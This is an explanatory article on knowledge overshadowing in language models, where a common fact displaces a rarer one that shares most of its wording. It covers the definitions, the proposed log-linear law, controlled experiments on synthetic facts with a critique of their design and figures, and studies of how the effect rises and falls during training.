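# Knowledge Overshadowing in Language Models: How Overlapping Training Contexts Blend Facts Together

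## What knowledge overshadowing is and how it is measured

Knowledge overshadowing is a type of factual error in which a large language model, asked about a less common fact, gives the answer to a more common one that shares most of the wording. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that is asked for a famous singer in North Korea and replies "Kim Jong Un". Kim is famous and in North Korea, but he is the country's leader, not a singer, so the word "singer" had almost no effect on the answer.

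The shared context is the words the two facts have in common, "a famous ... in North Korea is". "Singer" is the distinguishing token, the word that separates this question from one about the country's leader. The dominant fact is the one with more examples in the training text, here the fact about Kim, and the overshadowed fact is the one with fewer, here the name of an actual North Korean singer.

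Researchers call fluent but false output a "hallucination." Overshadowing produces amalgamated hallucinations, which are false statements put together from pieces of true ones. Zhang and colleagues report that the effect persists even when the training text contains only factual statements, so filtering out misinformation would not remove it.

### How a model comes to hold a fact

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a string of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, often the most probable, adds it to the string and repeats the step. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and gradually adjust its parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that the token that actually came next receives a higher probability. Fine-tuning continues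 this adjustment on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with answers.

A language model learns facts only indirectly, by learning to predict text. Training on a sentence about Dante's birth in Florence makes "Florence" somewhat more probable after similar text about Dante, and training on many such sentences makes it much more probable. *Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, stresses that models are trained to predict tokens and have no notion of truth. The parameters may also hold something cruder than a fact. According to Zhang, Li and Wu in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, models are biased towards learning which words appear together rather than the factual relation between them. A model that had learned only the word statistics would also give Florence as the place of Dante's death, though he died in Ravenna.

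### Two definitions

The formal definition dates from 2024. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, treat a prompt as a set of conditions. Condition A overshadows condition B when, for the continuation y that the model produces,

p(y | A, B) ≈ p(y | A).

The answer is about as probable without B in the prompt as with it. In the singer question, A is the shared context and B is the overshadowed condition, "singer".

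The same paper shows how two true statements then yield a false one. Let the training text contain many examples in which A and B lead to the answer C, and a few in which A and D lead to the answer E. A is the shared context, B and D are the distinguishing tokens, and C is the dominant answer. If the model's predictions for both prompts collapse to its prediction for A alone, it will tend to answer C each time, because C is what usually followed A. For the prompt with B this happens to be correct. For the prompt with D it produces "A and D, therefore C", a statement that appears nowhere in the training text. (The paper prints the false statement with E at the end. This is a slip, since its own measure of hallucination counts answers of C.)

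If the training data contained five examples of the dominant fact for each example of the other, a predictor that used only A would give the dominant answer a probability of 5/6, or about 83%, whichever question it received. If the software always picks the most probable answer, it would give the dominant answer every time.

In the 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues restate the idea in terms of tokens. They take two sets of training statements, one larger than the other. Each statement consists of a token sequence that both sets share, a sequence that distinguishes it, and an answer. Overshadowing occurs when the prompt combines the shared sequence with distinguishing tokens from the smaller set, but the model returns the larger set's answer.

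These definitions do not cover the same cases. The 2024 formula also holds when a condition is merely redundant and no error occurs. For example, deleting "European" from a question about the capital of the European country France changes nothing. The 2025 wording excludes such cases because it counts only wrong answers that belong to the rival fact. However, it refers only to output, and a model could produce the same output for another reason, such as guessing the most usual answer about a fact it had never learned. Experimenters mostly count wrong answers, as in the 2025 definition. CoDA, a method for correcting answers as the model generates them, still compares probabilities with and without part of the prompt.

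### Popularity, length, size and the hallucination rate

Three variables describe the conditions under which overshadowing occurs. The popularity ratio, P, is the number of training examples of the dominant fact divided by the number of examples of the overshadowed fact. The examples counted can be different facts that share an answer or rewordings of a single fact. One of the 2025 training sets, built from invented facts, contains five different event descriptions that all have "Dubai" as the answer to a question about location, and one whose answer is "Istanbul", so P is 5. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, build their artificial data in the same way, with P distinct dominant prompts that share a single answer. For an arithmetic task, however, Zhang and colleagues fill the larger set with rewordings of the fact that 8 is less than 11, and the smaller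 set with rewordings of the fact that 9.8 is greater than 9.11.

P is hard to measure outside such constructed data because no one can list every way ordinary text expresses a fact. The authors leave measuring real-world popularity precisely as an open problem.

Relative length, L, is the number of tokens in the shared context plus the number of distinguishing tokens, divided by the number of distinguishing tokens. For "A famous singer in North Korea is", the authors count six shared tokens and one distinguishing token, which gives (6 + 1)/1 = 7. A two-token distinguishing phrase in the same slot would give (6 + 2)/2 = 4. The 2024 paper used the ratio of shared tokens to distinguishing tokens, so its values are always lower by one. Model size, S, is the number of parameters.

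The outcome that researchers measure is the relative hallucination rate, R. With the letters used above,

R = p(C | A, D) / p(C | A, B).

The numerator is how often the model gives the dominant answer to the overshadowed question. The denominator is how often it gives that answer to the question where the answer is correct. If these rates are 45% and 90%, then R = 0.45/0.90 = 0.5. An R of 0 means the model never gives the dominant answer to the overshadowed question, and an R of 1 means that swapping the distinguishing tokens doesn't change how often the model gives it.

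The division corrects for models that have learned the dominant fact badly. Suppose a model gives the dominant answer to 30% of the questions where it is right and 27% of those where it is wrong. It makes few overshadowing errors in absolute terms, but its R is 0.9 because it hardly separates the two questions. R therefore does not show how often to expect an error. Huang and colleagues define both figures, calling the numerator the absolute overshadowing rate and R the relative overshadowing rate. R also does not account for the model's other answers. In the example with 90% and 45%, the remaining 55% of answers to the overshadowed question could be correct or wrong in some unrelated way, so an R of 0.5 does not mean that half the answers are right.

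### Errors that resemble overshadowing

A model may give a wrong answer because it never learned the fact or because it failed to recall a fact it had stored. Accuracy scores don't distinguish these causes, so in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately. They gave each model the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer should come, and counted the fact as stored if the model completed the passage correctly or answered a question attached to it. They then asked about the same fact without the passage, in several phrasings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. The gap between popular and rare facts was a few percentage points for storage but often more than 25 points for recall. Many errors about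 rare facts are evidently failures to recall stored knowledge, and overshadowing could explain some of them. The study does not establish this, because it graded answers only as right or wrong and did not check whether the wrong ones came from a more common competing fact.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, draw a similar line with a simpler test. If some rewording of the question, a different instruction or a different decoding setting brings out the right answer without adding hints, they label a confident error a semantic illusion. If nothing does, they label it a confabulation. Their model case comes from psychology: people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. This looks a good deal like overshadowing, with the ark and the animals as shared context and "Moses" as the word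 that should have changed the response. (The parallel is imperfect, since the question about Moses has no correct number as its answer.)

The line between confabulation and semantic illusion can be unclear here. Every rewording of the North Korea question still has to mention North Korea. If the dominant answer wins each time, the test will label the error a confabulation even though the singer's name was in the training text. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on the rewordings tried, and that adding more can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse. A fact that the model saw only a handful of times may also have left a weak trace, and whether one calls it unlearned or overshadowed then depends on how hard one looks for it.

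Learned falsehoods are easier to distinguish from overshadowing errors, at least in principle. Web text contains errors, and a model can repeat them. An overshadowing error has no such source, since a model can call Kim Jong Un a singer even if no training sentence does. In a controlled experiment, researchers can rule out a false source because they wrote the training data. For a model trained on a large part of the web, they would have to search the training text, which many companies do not release.

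A third neighbouring error occurs when the prompt includes a document with the right answer but the model answers from its parameters anyway. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes this as a common failure. In plain overshadowing, both facts come from training, and the model neglects words in the question. The 2025 paper evaluates CoDA partly on two test sets that create conflicts between prompt and memory. MemoTrap includes requests to end a familiar proverb with an unfamiliar word, such as finishing "actions speak louder than" with "thoughts". NQ-Swap pairs questions with passages in which the usual answer has been replaced. Zhang and colleagues noted in the 2024 paper that their experiments differed from MemoTrap because the uncommon sequence was part of the training data. Results on these two sets therefore concern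 a related problem, in which a learned pattern competes with an instruction or a passage, and are weaker evidence about competition between two learned facts.

Some authors use wider categories. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) defines an associated hallucination as a false answer that rests on learned associations with the subject of the question. The Kim Jong Un answer would qualify if one takes North Korea as the subject, but the category does not require a second fact with the same context. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) groups overshadowing with shortcuts and spurious correlations, on the intuition that in all of them one sequence of words in the prompt dominates the associations behind the output. The paper does not prove this, but the intuition is reasonable and suggests that the disagreement over categories is partly about vocabulary.

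### Origin of the term

Researchers had studied the factors behind knowledge overshadowing before anyone named it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of such documents went from 10 to 10,000. To test whether this relationship was causal, they deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and trained a smaller, 4.8-billion-parameter model from scratch. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had previously had many relevant documents. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) has since found that recall grows with both model size and topic frequency, but its evidence is only observational.

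This work explains why models miss rare facts but explains little about what they answer instead. Kang and Choi (2023) studied those wrong answers in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*. They give the example of a hypothetical model that names Toronto as the capital of Canada because "Toronto" appears with "Canada" more often than "Ottawa" does. GPT-J, a real model with 6 billion parameters, answered that Google owns Bell Labs. The correct answer was Nokia, which appeared with Bell Labs in 1,744 documents, compared with 5,167 for Google. In 38% of GPT-J's failures, the wrong answer had appeared with the subject more often than the right one. The share reached 95% for the rarest pairings, partly because when the right answer almost never appears with the subject, nearly any other candidate appears with it more often.

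Kang and Choi counted pairs of words, each made up of a subject and a possible answer. In July 2024, Zhang and colleagues coined the term "knowledge overshadowing" and compared whole prompts that overlap. In their opening example, a model answered a request for female researchers in deep learning with Yoshua Bengio, who is a man. They also distinguished the effect from rarity. According to the 2025 paper, even a fact that is not rare can be overshadowed by a more dominant one, which is why P is a ratio and not a count.

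That follow-up came out in February 2025 and added the token-based definition and the log-linear law, which claims that R rises linearly with the logarithm of each of P, L and S. Zhang and colleagues published it that July in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, at the association's meeting in Vienna. By August, *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) had given the term its own entry, but used it more loosely for any case in which parts of a prompt take up too much of the model's attention. That definition does not mention a second fact.

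## Experiments that train models on deliberately unbalanced facts

Because P is hard to measure in ordinary text, researchers have to write their own training data to test whether imbalance causes overshadowing. Zhang and colleagues first did this in 2024, after probing the open model OLMo and finding signs of a link between frequency and error, and they extended the work in the 2025 paper. In both studies, they trained models on groups of facts in which one answer had many more examples than another, then asked about the rarer fact and counted how often the models gave the common answer.

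### Facts made of random tokens

For the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues made meaningless facts by joining random tokens from the vocabulary of Pythia, a family of open research models. Each fact consists of a context it shares with other facts, tokens that distinguish it from them, and an answer. The researchers illustrate this structure with "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day", where "Happy" is the shared context, "New" and "Groundhog" are the distinguishing tokens, and "Year" and "Day" are the answers.

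Training on gibberish lets researchers know P exactly, because a particular random sequence almost certainly never appeared in the model's earlier training data, whereas most real singers and politicians appear in web text an unknown number of times. Researchers can also set L to any value by adding or removing tokens, which is hard to do with an English sentence without changing its meaning. The right answer is also beyond dispute, because the training data defines it.

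Using random tokens makes the experiments somewhat less realistic. A language model has already learned what the word "singer" means and could use that meaning to rule out a head of state. A random token has no prior meaning, so the model can only memorise what follows it. The rates for random tokens may therefore overstate how often overshadowing affects ordinary questions.

The 2025 experiments change one variable at a time. P takes the values 2:1, 5:1, 10:1, 25:1, 50:1 and 100:1, and L runs from 1:1 to 100:1. P and L each stay at 5:1 when not being tested, which for L means four shared tokens for each distinguishing token. The tests of S use ten models: five sizes of Pythia from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, Phi-2 (2.8 billion), GPT-J (6 billion), Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and a 13-billion-parameter Llama. All date from 2021 to 2023 and are several generations behind the models in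 use in late 2026.

Each overshadowed fact evidently had exactly one training example, which the model saw once in each pass through the data. The main text omits this detail, but it can be inferred from the size of the dataset. At 2:1, a set contains two examples of the dominant fact and one of the overshadowed fact. If the sets at the other ratios also contain one overshadowed example, one set at each of the six ratios adds up to 3 + 6 + 11 + 26 + 51 + 101 = 198 examples. With 100 sets per ratio at each of six lengths, the total would be 118,800, close to the reported 118,000.

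Each overshadowed fact appeared only once in the training data, which limits what the experiments can show about P, the ratio of dominant to overshadowed examples. Going from 10:1 to 100:1 raises the ratio, but it also raises the number of dominant examples from 10 to 100, so the design cannot separate the two effects. Comparing 10:1 with 100:10 would separate them, because only the number of examples changes and the ratio stays the same. The experiments also don't test the paper's claim that a fact can be overshadowed without being rare.

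The published version gives the size of the synthetic data as 19.6 million tokens in the text but 1.96 million in a table. Zhang and colleagues had reported only 11,800 synthetic examples in their February 2025 preprint. Dividing 19.6 million by 118,000, or 1.96 million by 11,800, gives about 166 tokens per example. The larger number of examples fits the described design, so 19.6 million is probably correct and the table's figure is probably out of date.

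A second, more important discrepancy is whether the models were pretrained or only fine-tuned. In the main text of the published paper, Zhang and colleagues write that they pretrained each model "from scratch" on the synthetic data, starting from random parameters. The appendix gives settings only for fine-tuning, which adjusts an already trained model. These include 40 passes through the data and a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) of 0.00001, which is typical of fine-tuning. The appendix also puts the time needed "to fine-tune the synthetic dataset" with Llama-2-7B at more than 100 hours on four processors. The 2024 paper lists the same settings and describes its experiments as fine-tuning throughout, explaining that the researchers lacked the computing resources to pretrain a large model.

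The experiments probably started from the released models. This makes little difference for P and L, since the random facts were new to every model. It seriously complicates the results for S, because the released models differ in architecture and earlier training as well as in size. The results for L may also have a smaller problem. Llama and Mistral split text into tokens differently from Pythia, so if the models received the random sequences as text, the true lengths would differ from the stated ones.

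### What the random facts showed

Only the 2024 paper gives the synthetic results as numbers. The table shows R, the relative hallucination rate, in percent.

| Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 78.5 | 86.2 | 96.3 | 100.0 | 90.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.3 | 88.1 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 90.6 |
| GPT-J-6B | 76.6 | 85.2 | 95.1 | 98.3 | 88.8 |
| Phi-2 (2.8B) | 72.5 | 88.9 | 94.5 | 99.0 | 88.7 |
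| Pythia-2.8B | 63.4 | 85.1 | 87.0 | 92.7 | 82.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 66.3 | 71.1 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 78.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 38.9 | 80.3 | 94.7 | 99.5 | 78.4 |
| Pythia-410M | 57.4 | 76.3 | 88.8 | 92.4 | 78.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 46.6 | 74.2 | 92.6 | 95.8 | 77.3 |

The rate rises at every step for every model. Llama-2-7B goes from 78.5% at 10:1 to 100% at 100:1, and Pythia-160M, the smallest model, goes from 46.6% to 95.8%. A model that ignored the distinguishing tokens would have an R of 100% at any ratio, so the models still made some use of those tokens at 10:1, and less as the imbalance grew. Because the imbalance was set deliberately, these results are much better evidence that imbalance raises the rate than a correlation in web text would be.

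The size of the rates is less certain than their direction. The 2024 paper's table gives an R of 99.0% for Phi-2 on synthetic facts at 100:1, but a later comparison in the same paper gives 47.8% with no correction applied. For Llama-2-7B at 10:1, the table gives 78.5% and the comparison gives 56.3%. In the 2025 graphs, the synthetic rates stay around 60% or below, even at 100:1. A different length of shared context could account for these gaps, since the 2025 experiments on P fix L at 5 and the 2024 paper does not state the length behind its table. Neither paper discusses the differences, and a figure such as "100% at 100:1" cannot be taken as a general property of Llama-2.

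As expected, the hallucination rate in the 2024 experiments rose as the shared context grew from the same length as the distinguishing tokens to 100 times their length. The rate rose less steeply in larger models, which already had high rates with short contexts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a short phrase carries less information, so its meaning is harder to separate from that of the long context around it.

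The listed L setting of 1:1 makes little sense under the 2025 definition, because it leaves no shared tokens, and two facts with nothing in common cannot overshadow each other. The appendix lists lengths only from 2:1 upward. The 1:1 setting may be left over from the 2024 definition, in which it meant that the two parts were equally long.

Zhang and colleagues also investigated what kind of learning produces the errors. Each training example pushes the model's parameters in some direction, and the gradient signal-to-noise ratio measures how consistent that direction is across examples. They used this measure as an indicator of how readily a model generalises from its examples, and found that it rose and fell with the hallucination rate across different ratios and lengths. When they increased weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small and usually helps a model generalise,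 the hallucination rate rose. They conclude that overshadowing is a case of over-generalisation, in which the model learns the common pattern so well that it applies it to the exception.

The random facts were well suited to producing this result. In the 2025 paper's notation, each dominant example has its own distinguishing sequence, so at 100:1 a model sees 100 different sequences with the same answer and one with a different answer. A model that ignores the distinguishing tokens and always gives the common answer is right 100 times out of 101. The North Korean case is less extreme, because web text contains plenty of evidence that the word "singer" changes the answer to a question.

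### Fine-tuning on invented facts

The authors also fine-tuned models on facts in plain English. They built most of these from CounterFact, a public collection of deliberately false statements, so that the models could not have learned the answers in earlier training. One of the false statements is that the opera singer Jan Peerce performed jazz at festivals. The authors turned each statement into a question and an answer, and created four tasks this way in the 2024 paper.

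In the time task, the model learns when an event happened, with randomly assigned future years such as 2028. In the location task, it learns where an event happened. In the gender task, it is told what a person did and has to give that person's gender, which in some cases is non-binary. The negation task pairs questions such as "who is a renowned physicist until 20?" with the same question containing "not", and each version has a different invented name as its answer.

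As the imbalance in the training data increased from 10:1 to 100:1, Llama-2-7B's relative hallucination rate rose from 45.7% to 70.5% on the time task, from 51.2% to 74.4% on location, from 57.8% to 68.2% on gender, and from 72.7% to 83.0% on negation. Pythia-410M had much lower rates on time, rising from 16.5% to 26.3%, but reached 60.0% on location. Zhang and colleagues suggest that overshadowing is a fundamental property of models that predict one token after another. The direction of the effect is consistent across tasks and models, but the experiments don't establish that it is fundamental to such models because they include no other kind for comparison.

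The differences in rates between the tasks fit the finding on length. In the time and location tasks, the questions differ in the whole event description, which is longer than the wording they share. In the negation task, which has the highest rates, the two versions differ only in the word "not". This comparison is loose because the tasks also differ in other ways, and language models were already known to overlook negation.

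The 2025 paper adds three tasks. One asks which of three events came first, and its dominant and overshadowed versions differ in whether "before" or "after" links the events. Another is the arithmetic task with 9.8 and 9.11, and the third contrasts familiar proverbs with MemoTrap's requests for an unusual ending. The seven language tasks and the random facts form the Overshadow dataset, which Zhang and colleagues later used to test CoDA.

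Each language task contains 1,980 examples in ten sets of 198, so there are only ten overshadowed facts at each ratio. If the authors scored one answer per fact, a single changed answer would move the error rate in one run by ten percentage points. They repeated each experiment five times, and the 2024 paper reports narrow margins, such as 45.7 ± 0.9 for Llama-2-7B on time at 10:1. Those margins measure how much the result varied between runs, not how much it would have changed with another ten facts.

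### The log-linear law and how well it fits

From the synthetic experiments, Zhang and colleagues derive three formulas:

R(P) = a log(P/Pc)

R(L) = b log(L/Lc)

R(S) = c log(S/Sc)

The constants a, b and c set how steeply the hallucination rate rises, and Pc, Lc and Sc are the values at which it would be zero. With base-10 logarithms, every tenfold increase in P adds the same amount, a, to the rate. Raising P from 2:1 to 20:1 should therefore increase the rate as much as raising it from 10:1 to 100:1.

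The 2024 figures provide a simple check. On the time task, Llama-2-7B's rate rises by 24.8 points between 10:1 and 100:1, so a is 24.8. A straight line through those two points predicts 55.6% at 25:1 and 63.0% at 50:1, which are about five and four points above the observed rates of 50.4% and 58.8%. The next table shows the results of the same check for several other cases.

| Model and task | 25:1, line | 25:1, observed | 50:1, line | 50:1, observed |
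|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, time | 55.6 | 50.4 | 63.0 | 58.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, location | 60.4 | 59.4 | 67.4 | 67.8 |
| Phi-2, time | 33.8 | 37.5 | 42.0 | 42.8 |
| GPT-J-6B, location | 47.6 | 40.2 | 61.8 | 52.4 |
| Pythia-410M, location | 42.2 | 33.6 | 51.1 | 42.6 |
| Pythia-160M, random facts | 66.2 | 74.2 | 81.0 | 92.6 |

The line fits Llama-2-7B almost exactly on the location task. It is too high by seven to nine points for GPT-J and Pythia-410M on the same task, because their rates climb slowly at first and then jump between 50:1 and 100:1. It is too low by eight to twelve points for Pythia-160M on random facts, because the rate climbs fast and then levels off. A line fitted to all four data points, instead of drawn through the first and last, would miss by less. The rate clearly grows with P, and more slowly than P itself, but these figures do not establish that the growth is logarithmic.

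No straight line can hold indefinitely, because a logarithm grows without limit. R can exceed 100% only if the model gives the dominant answer more often to the wrong question than to the right one. The line for Pythia-160M passes 100% at a ratio of about 122:1. Popular and obscure facts in web text can easily differ by more than that, so the formula would fail for many of the cases it is meant to predict.

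An S-shaped curve is the usual choice for a quantity with a floor and a ceiling. For Pythia-160M, a logistic curve in log P through the same two end points gives 76.2% at 25:1 and 89.5% at 50:1, much closer than the straight line to the observed 74.2% and 92.6%. On the time task with Llama-2-7B, it does no better than the straight line. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) found a similar flattening outside controlled training experiments, when it tested how accurately a model reproduced the details of scientific papers. Among 81 records that were at least partly correct, accuracy rose with the logarithm of a paper's citation count (a correlation of 0.75), then flattened near its maximum at around 1,000 citations. The study measured correct recall rather than overshadowing, and it used citations as a stand-in for training examples, but it shows that a log-linear trend can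 fit the middle of a range and fail at the top.

The experiments included no balanced sets, so it is hard to tell how much of the measured rate comes from imbalance and how much from other causes, such as the difficulty of learning any fact from one example. The line for Llama-2-7B on time gives a rate of 20.9% at 1:1, when neither fact is dominant, and reaches zero only when the supposedly overshadowed fact has about seven times as many examples as the other.

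The synthetic results weakly support the law for model size. The Pythia models are the best comparison because they share a design and training data. Their average rate rises only about one point, from 77.3% to 78.4%, as size increases ninefold from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters. It then reaches 82.1% at 2.8 billion. Phi-2 has the same number of parameters as the largest Pythia but averages 88.7%. That 6.6-point gap is wider than the 4.8-point gap between the smallest and largest Pythia, so some of the apparent effect of size must come from other differences between model families.

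The evidence for a size effect is stronger at 10:1, where the four models from other families have rates of 72.5% to 78.5% and the Pythia models range from 38.9% to 66.3%. At 100:1, nearly every model is close to the maximum rate, and Pythia-160M has a higher rate than Pythia-2.8B. The effect of size therefore depends on the imbalance. The law does not describe this interaction, because it has a separate formula for each variable and no rule for combining them. Whether larger models are more prone to overshadowing is disputed, and measurements during training provide more direct evidence.

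### The 8% prediction error

Zhang and colleagues make the stronger claim that the law can forecast errors before anyone trains a model. To test this, they used the curves fitted to random facts to predict hallucination rates for models fine-tuned on the language tasks. They report an average relative error of 8.0%, which for a true rate of 50% would mean a prediction of 46% or 54%. Predictions for S were slightly better than those for P and L. The researchers attribute this to wording in the fine-tuning data that resembled text from the models' earlier training, which would make the true values of P and L less certain.

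The researchers tested P with Llama-7B on time, proverbs and the ordering of events, S on location, negation and arithmetic, and L with GPT-J and Pythia-410M on a mixture of tasks. It does not seem possible that one curve per variable produced the predictions, which would have made the average error of 8.0% across all of these impressive. In the graphs for Llama-7B, the rates over the same range of P lie roughly between 30% and 60% on the time task and between 50% and 90% on the ordering of events, so no single curve in P can come within 8% of both.

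The authors must therefore have adjusted something for each task, perhaps one of the constants or the value of L. They do not say what they adjusted or give values for the constants. If the adjustment used results from the fine-tuned models, the test shows only that the curves have similar shapes, and a developer could not have made the forecast in advance.

It would also help to know how well a simpler method predicts the rates. In the 2024 paper, Llama-2-7B's rates on the gender task range from 57.8% to 68.2%. Guessing the average, 62.4%, at every ratio would give a mean relative error of 5.3%. This comparison is a little unfair because the method requires knowing the average beforehand, but it shows that an error of 8% is weak evidence for any particular law when rates vary little.

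### What the location task measures

The sample data for the location task raise a more basic question about what the experiments test. All examples begin with the question "Where was this event location?" In the 5:1 set, the five events with the answer "Dubai" have nothing to do with one another:

- Leonardo Balada accepts a job offer and moves to Paris.
- Sylvano Bussotti starts learning jazz from experienced musicians.
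- An unnamed party moves because of business opportunities in the US.
- A survey finds that Pidgeon Island is in Asia.
- Sylvano Bussotti discovers a passion for jazz.

The overshadowed example, with the answer "Istanbul", states that the company Majorette decided to relocate its headquarters from Paris to London.

The six examples share only the question at the start, which would be the same for any event. A model that answers "Dubai" for Majorette has learned that "Dubai" is usually the right answer to this kind of question, rather than confused Majorette with a similar event. A student might guess "C" in the same way after noticing that most answers in a test are C. Researchers who study classifiers call this a bias toward the majority class.

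Zhang and colleagues came close to acknowledging this in the February 2025 preprint, where they wrote that "the whole event description is overshadowed" and that the model tends to give the dominant location regardless of the event. The published version omits that sentence. The task does meet their formal definition, since the question counts as a shared token sequence and the event description as a distinguishing one. But it differs greatly from the example of the singer in North Korea, where the shared words already narrow the answer to a few famous people.

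The value of L is also a problem here. The paper gives L as 5:1 whenever it is not under test, but counting words and punctuation marks as tokens, the shared question has six and the sentence about Majorette has eleven, so L is (6 + 11)/11, or about 1.5. With so little shared context, the log-linear law would predict few errors, yet the 2024 rates for Llama-2-7B on location start at 51.2%. The frequency of the answer appears to account for most of the errors.

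The answers also clash with the events. Someone who reads that a company is moving from Paris to London would not guess Istanbul. This usefully prevents a pretrained model from working out the answer, but it also means the model has to memorise an arbitrary label that conflicts with the text, from a single example. Errors on such a task are weak evidence of how a model handles facts that make sense.

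The time task has a similar structure, with years in place of cities. The negation and event-ordering tasks are closer to the original idea because the two versions of a question share most of their wording. But they test whether a model attends to "not" or "after", which has more to do with logic and language than with stored facts. None of the seven tasks involves two similar people or places, one well known and one obscure, whose details a model could mix up.

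### Controlled studies by other groups

No one appears to have published a rerun of these experiments on newer models. Later work has mostly assumed the effect exists. *ActiShade* (2026), for example, applies it to questions that need several steps of reasoning and retrieval, where an early overshadowing error sends the search in the wrong direction. Huang and colleagues came closest to replicating the experiments when they built similar artificial data and tracked the effect during training.

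Other studies that use invented facts bear on how far these findings apply to ordinary training. For *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent events, write about them in news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts, and write questions about the details. For their multiple-choice tests, they kept only the questions that GPT-4o could not answer without seeing the documents. They then trained models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2, Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 families, all newer than the Llama model in the overshadowing experiments.

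The invented documents made up 5% of the training examples, and the rest was ordinary web text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also tried 50% and 100%, but the models then seemed to memorise the documents word for word, with no visible period of generalisation. The overshadowing experiments trained models for 40 passes over data containing only artificial facts. The comparison suggests that models trained this way may learn differently from models trained on the same facts scattered through a large body of text, though it does not show that the overshadowing results are wrong.

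The models also improved least at answering questions when they trained on structured lists of facts, and more when they trained on varied documents. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an overshadowed fact appears in a single short wording, which may be close to the worst way to teach it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also found signs that their models relied partly on the overall distribution of the fictional data rather than on individual facts. This is the same kind of shortcut as answering "Dubai" to every question about location. However, Kirchenbauer and colleagues did not vary P or check whether the models confused similar events.

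*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) casts doubt on whether overshadowing changes as smoothly as the log-linear law predicts. Its experiments mix invented biographies into web text and vary both the share of biographies and the size of the model. The amount learned can jump abruptly at certain points, which does not happen when models train on biographies alone. The study measured how many biographies the models learned and did not test for overshadowing. But if a model can suddenly start to learn a rare fact once the fact is frequent enough or the model is large enough, the rate at which a common fact displaces it could drop just as suddenly.

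The closest independent test of confusion between similar people comes from *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), a study of whether software can detect hallucinations. The training data describe invented people, and each surname is correlated with a particular attribute. The parameter ρ sets the strength of this correlation, from 0, where the surname is unrelated to the attribute, to 1, where the surname determines it. The experiments include models trained from scratch and a fine-tuned version of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model.

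After training, the models answered questions about people who did not appear in the data. When ρ was high, they tended to give the attribute that went with the surname. In overshadowing terms, the surname is the shared context and the rest of the name is the distinguishing part. The detection methods, including one that uses the model's internal activity, also performed worse as ρ rose, so these errors may be hard to catch as well as common.

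This is better evidence about similar entities than the location task, because the people share part of their names. But overshadowing also requires that the model has learned a correct fact that it could lose, and the people in the test questions were absent from the training data. For an unknown person, the usual attribute of the surname is a reasonable guess. A direct test would need a lesser-known person who does appear in the training data, with the same surname and a different attribute. The experimenter could then increase the number of texts about the better-known namesake, keep the number about the other person fixed, and count how often the model gives the wrong person's details.

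## Measurements during training and inside the network

Zhang and colleagues measured each model only once, after training had ended, which cannot show whether the model was unable to learn the overshadowed fact or had not learned it yet. Huang and colleagues, who presented their work at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, measured R after every pass through the data. They then looked inside the networks for components that changed as the errors appeared and disappeared. They call the whole framework PhantomCircuit.

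### How overshadowing rises and falls

The training data follow the 2025 design with random tokens. Each example has four shared tokens, one distinguishing token and one answer token. Huang and colleagues set P to 5, 25 or 100 and the dataset size to 0.26, 2.6 or 26 million tokens. They trained Pythia models of 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters from scratch. After each pass, they tested 500 dominant prompts and 500 overshadowed ones.

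R went through up to three phases. It rose during onset because the model learned to connect the shared tokens with the dominant answer, stayed above 90% during the phase called duration, and fell during recovery as the model learned the exceptions. In many settings R came close to 100% early in training and ended at 0%, although the data stayed equally unbalanced throughout. The final rate therefore depends on the length of training as well as the degree of imbalance.

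A model that has recovered, as measured by R, may still not give the right answer. The test prompts also came from the training data, so a model can recover by memorising each exception over many passes over the data. In ordinary pretraining, a model may see an obscure fact only a few times.

Raising P from 5 to 100 shortened or removed the onset. It also shortened the time above 90%, which seems to contradict the finding that greater imbalance makes overshadowing worse. The fixed size of the dataset explains this. At six tokens per example, 2.6 million tokens hold about 72,000 overshadowed facts when P is 5 but only about 4,300 when P is 100. As Huang and colleagues point out, the model at 100:1 had far fewer exceptions to memorise. To measure how the ratio affects recovery, they would have had to keep the number of overshadowed facts constant and let the dataset grow.

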